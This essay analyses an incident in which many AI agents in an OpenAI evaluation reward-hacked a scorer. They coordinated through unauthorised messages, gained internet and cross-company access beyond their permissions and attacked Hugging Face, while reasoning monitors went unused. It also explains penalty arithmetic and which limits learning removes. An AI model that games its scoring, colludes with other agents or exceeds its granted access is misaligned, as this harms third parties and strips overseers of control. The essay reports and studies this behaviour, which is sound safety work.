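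Running many copies of an agent makes it more likely that at least one will find an exploit, and communication lets the others use it too. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit. The chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. If the agents work alone, only about one on average will be able to use it, but if they share what they find, all 1,200 can use it once any agent finds it.

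Pooling also lets a group repeat a trial that a single agent could run only once. An agent in the evaluation could ruin its own task by experimenting, but some agents took that risk so that the others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent would have managed.

Barak and Edelman had thought this kind of sacrifice unlikely. They imagined an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. It could plant a faulty test, accept a low reward now and collect high rewards later, but they argued that a system trained to maximise its reward on each task separately wouldn't do this. The July agents did sometimes sacrifice their own tasks for a wider benefit. This is imperfect evidence against their argument, because recruiters among the agents looked for volunteers that had little budget left and therefore little to lose.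 OpenAI had also trained its models to work together in some settings, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests that the unauthorised communication arose from that training.

Having many agents didn't guarantee success, either. During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer as they imagined it. They got in each other's way, and activity dropped when many of their runs ended. Extra copies would help even less in a hospital, because a thousand copies of a medical system would still share the same beds, and none could design a treatment around a result that won't arrive for six months.

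### A mistaken belief about the scorer

Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the right answers, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. The published description of the evaluation mentioned such a check, but OpenAI's version didn't include it. OpenAI says the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

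Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, and secondarily a search for answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers online, as did early coverage by Fortune (2026). But OpenAI agrees that many agents' beliefs about the scorer led them to continue for days after they had the answer.

This strongly supports the view that wrong beliefs misdirect an agent. Better-informed agents would still have cheated, since they could have submitted the answers they had worked out, but they would have had much less reason to attack another company. The agents' ignorance of the scorer did not change their proxy score, and it made the damage worse.

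It also shows that agents don't always correct their beliefs, even when attempts are easy to make, because an agent can learn from an attempt only if it receives the result. An agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it couldn't normally tell the others what had happened.

Most of the activity came from tasks the agents had little chance of solving honestly. OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The marking also gave the agents no reason to stop. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, says an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent caught cheating received the same mark as one that admitted it couldn't solve the task.

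The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate. Let a pass earn 1, an honest failure 0 and a detected exploit −*c*, and let *s* be the chance that an exploit succeeds. For an agent that can't solve the task honestly, trying the exploit pays on average if

*s* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

An exploit with any chance of success is worth trying when *c* is zero, but it has to work more than 90% of the time when *c* is 9. A hospital would normally impose a heavy penalty on a system caught harming patients, so an exploit that was unlikely to succeed but worth trying in the evaluation wouldn't be worth trying there. Knox thinks the lack of a penalty was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour, though training may also have made them persistent however they were scored.

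No one stopped the attempts quickly, either. Visible trials restrain an agent only if someone is watching and has the authority to intervene. An agent had left its first message for other agents on 12 May, during an earlier training run. An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but didn't run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

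The incident also took place under unusual conditions. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, and later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. The agents also knew a great deal about computer security and used an enormous amount of computation. Their behaviour is evidence that restraint fails for knowledgeable agents that can make many attempts in software, but it provides very little evidence about agents that know almost nothing or have to grow cells in a laboratory.

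### Limits that learning can remove

The agents started the evaluation with no internet access and no permitted way to contact each other. They gained both, and then access to other companies' systems. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent he had studied seemed to be mapping out what it could do. Anyone who judged the agents' reach by their initial permissions would have badly underestimated it.

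In software, an agent often lacks access only because it does not know about a flaw in the barrier. Once it discovers the flaw, it has more reach, even though nobody granted it. If the hospital physically has no acid, however, the agent cannot produce any by reasoning, though it may be able to order some if it can send orders to a supplier.

| Limit | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has supplied the means | A person or company that supplies them |
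| A result takes months to appear | A quicker proxy, or an accurate simulation |
| Software blocks access | Discovery of a flaw, or a grant of permission |
| The agent doesn't know how its score works | Documents, or trials with feedback |
| The agent holds a false belief | Evidence that the belief is wrong |

The last two limits are the least dependable, because an agent that learns anything useful is likely to weaken them. Physical delay is more durable because learning can't make a tumour respond faster, though it can reduce the number of responses an agent has to wait for. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps to develop, and each step depends on a result that takes six months. Trial and error needs at least five years, even if every step works the first time. An agent that can correctly predict eight of the ten results needs only one year.

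That prediction is much easier in some fields than in others. A programmer can usually copy software and test it exactly as it will run. A medical system would have to rely on a model of the body, because a patient can't be copied. That model would be wrong in places, and finding the errors from real results would still take months.
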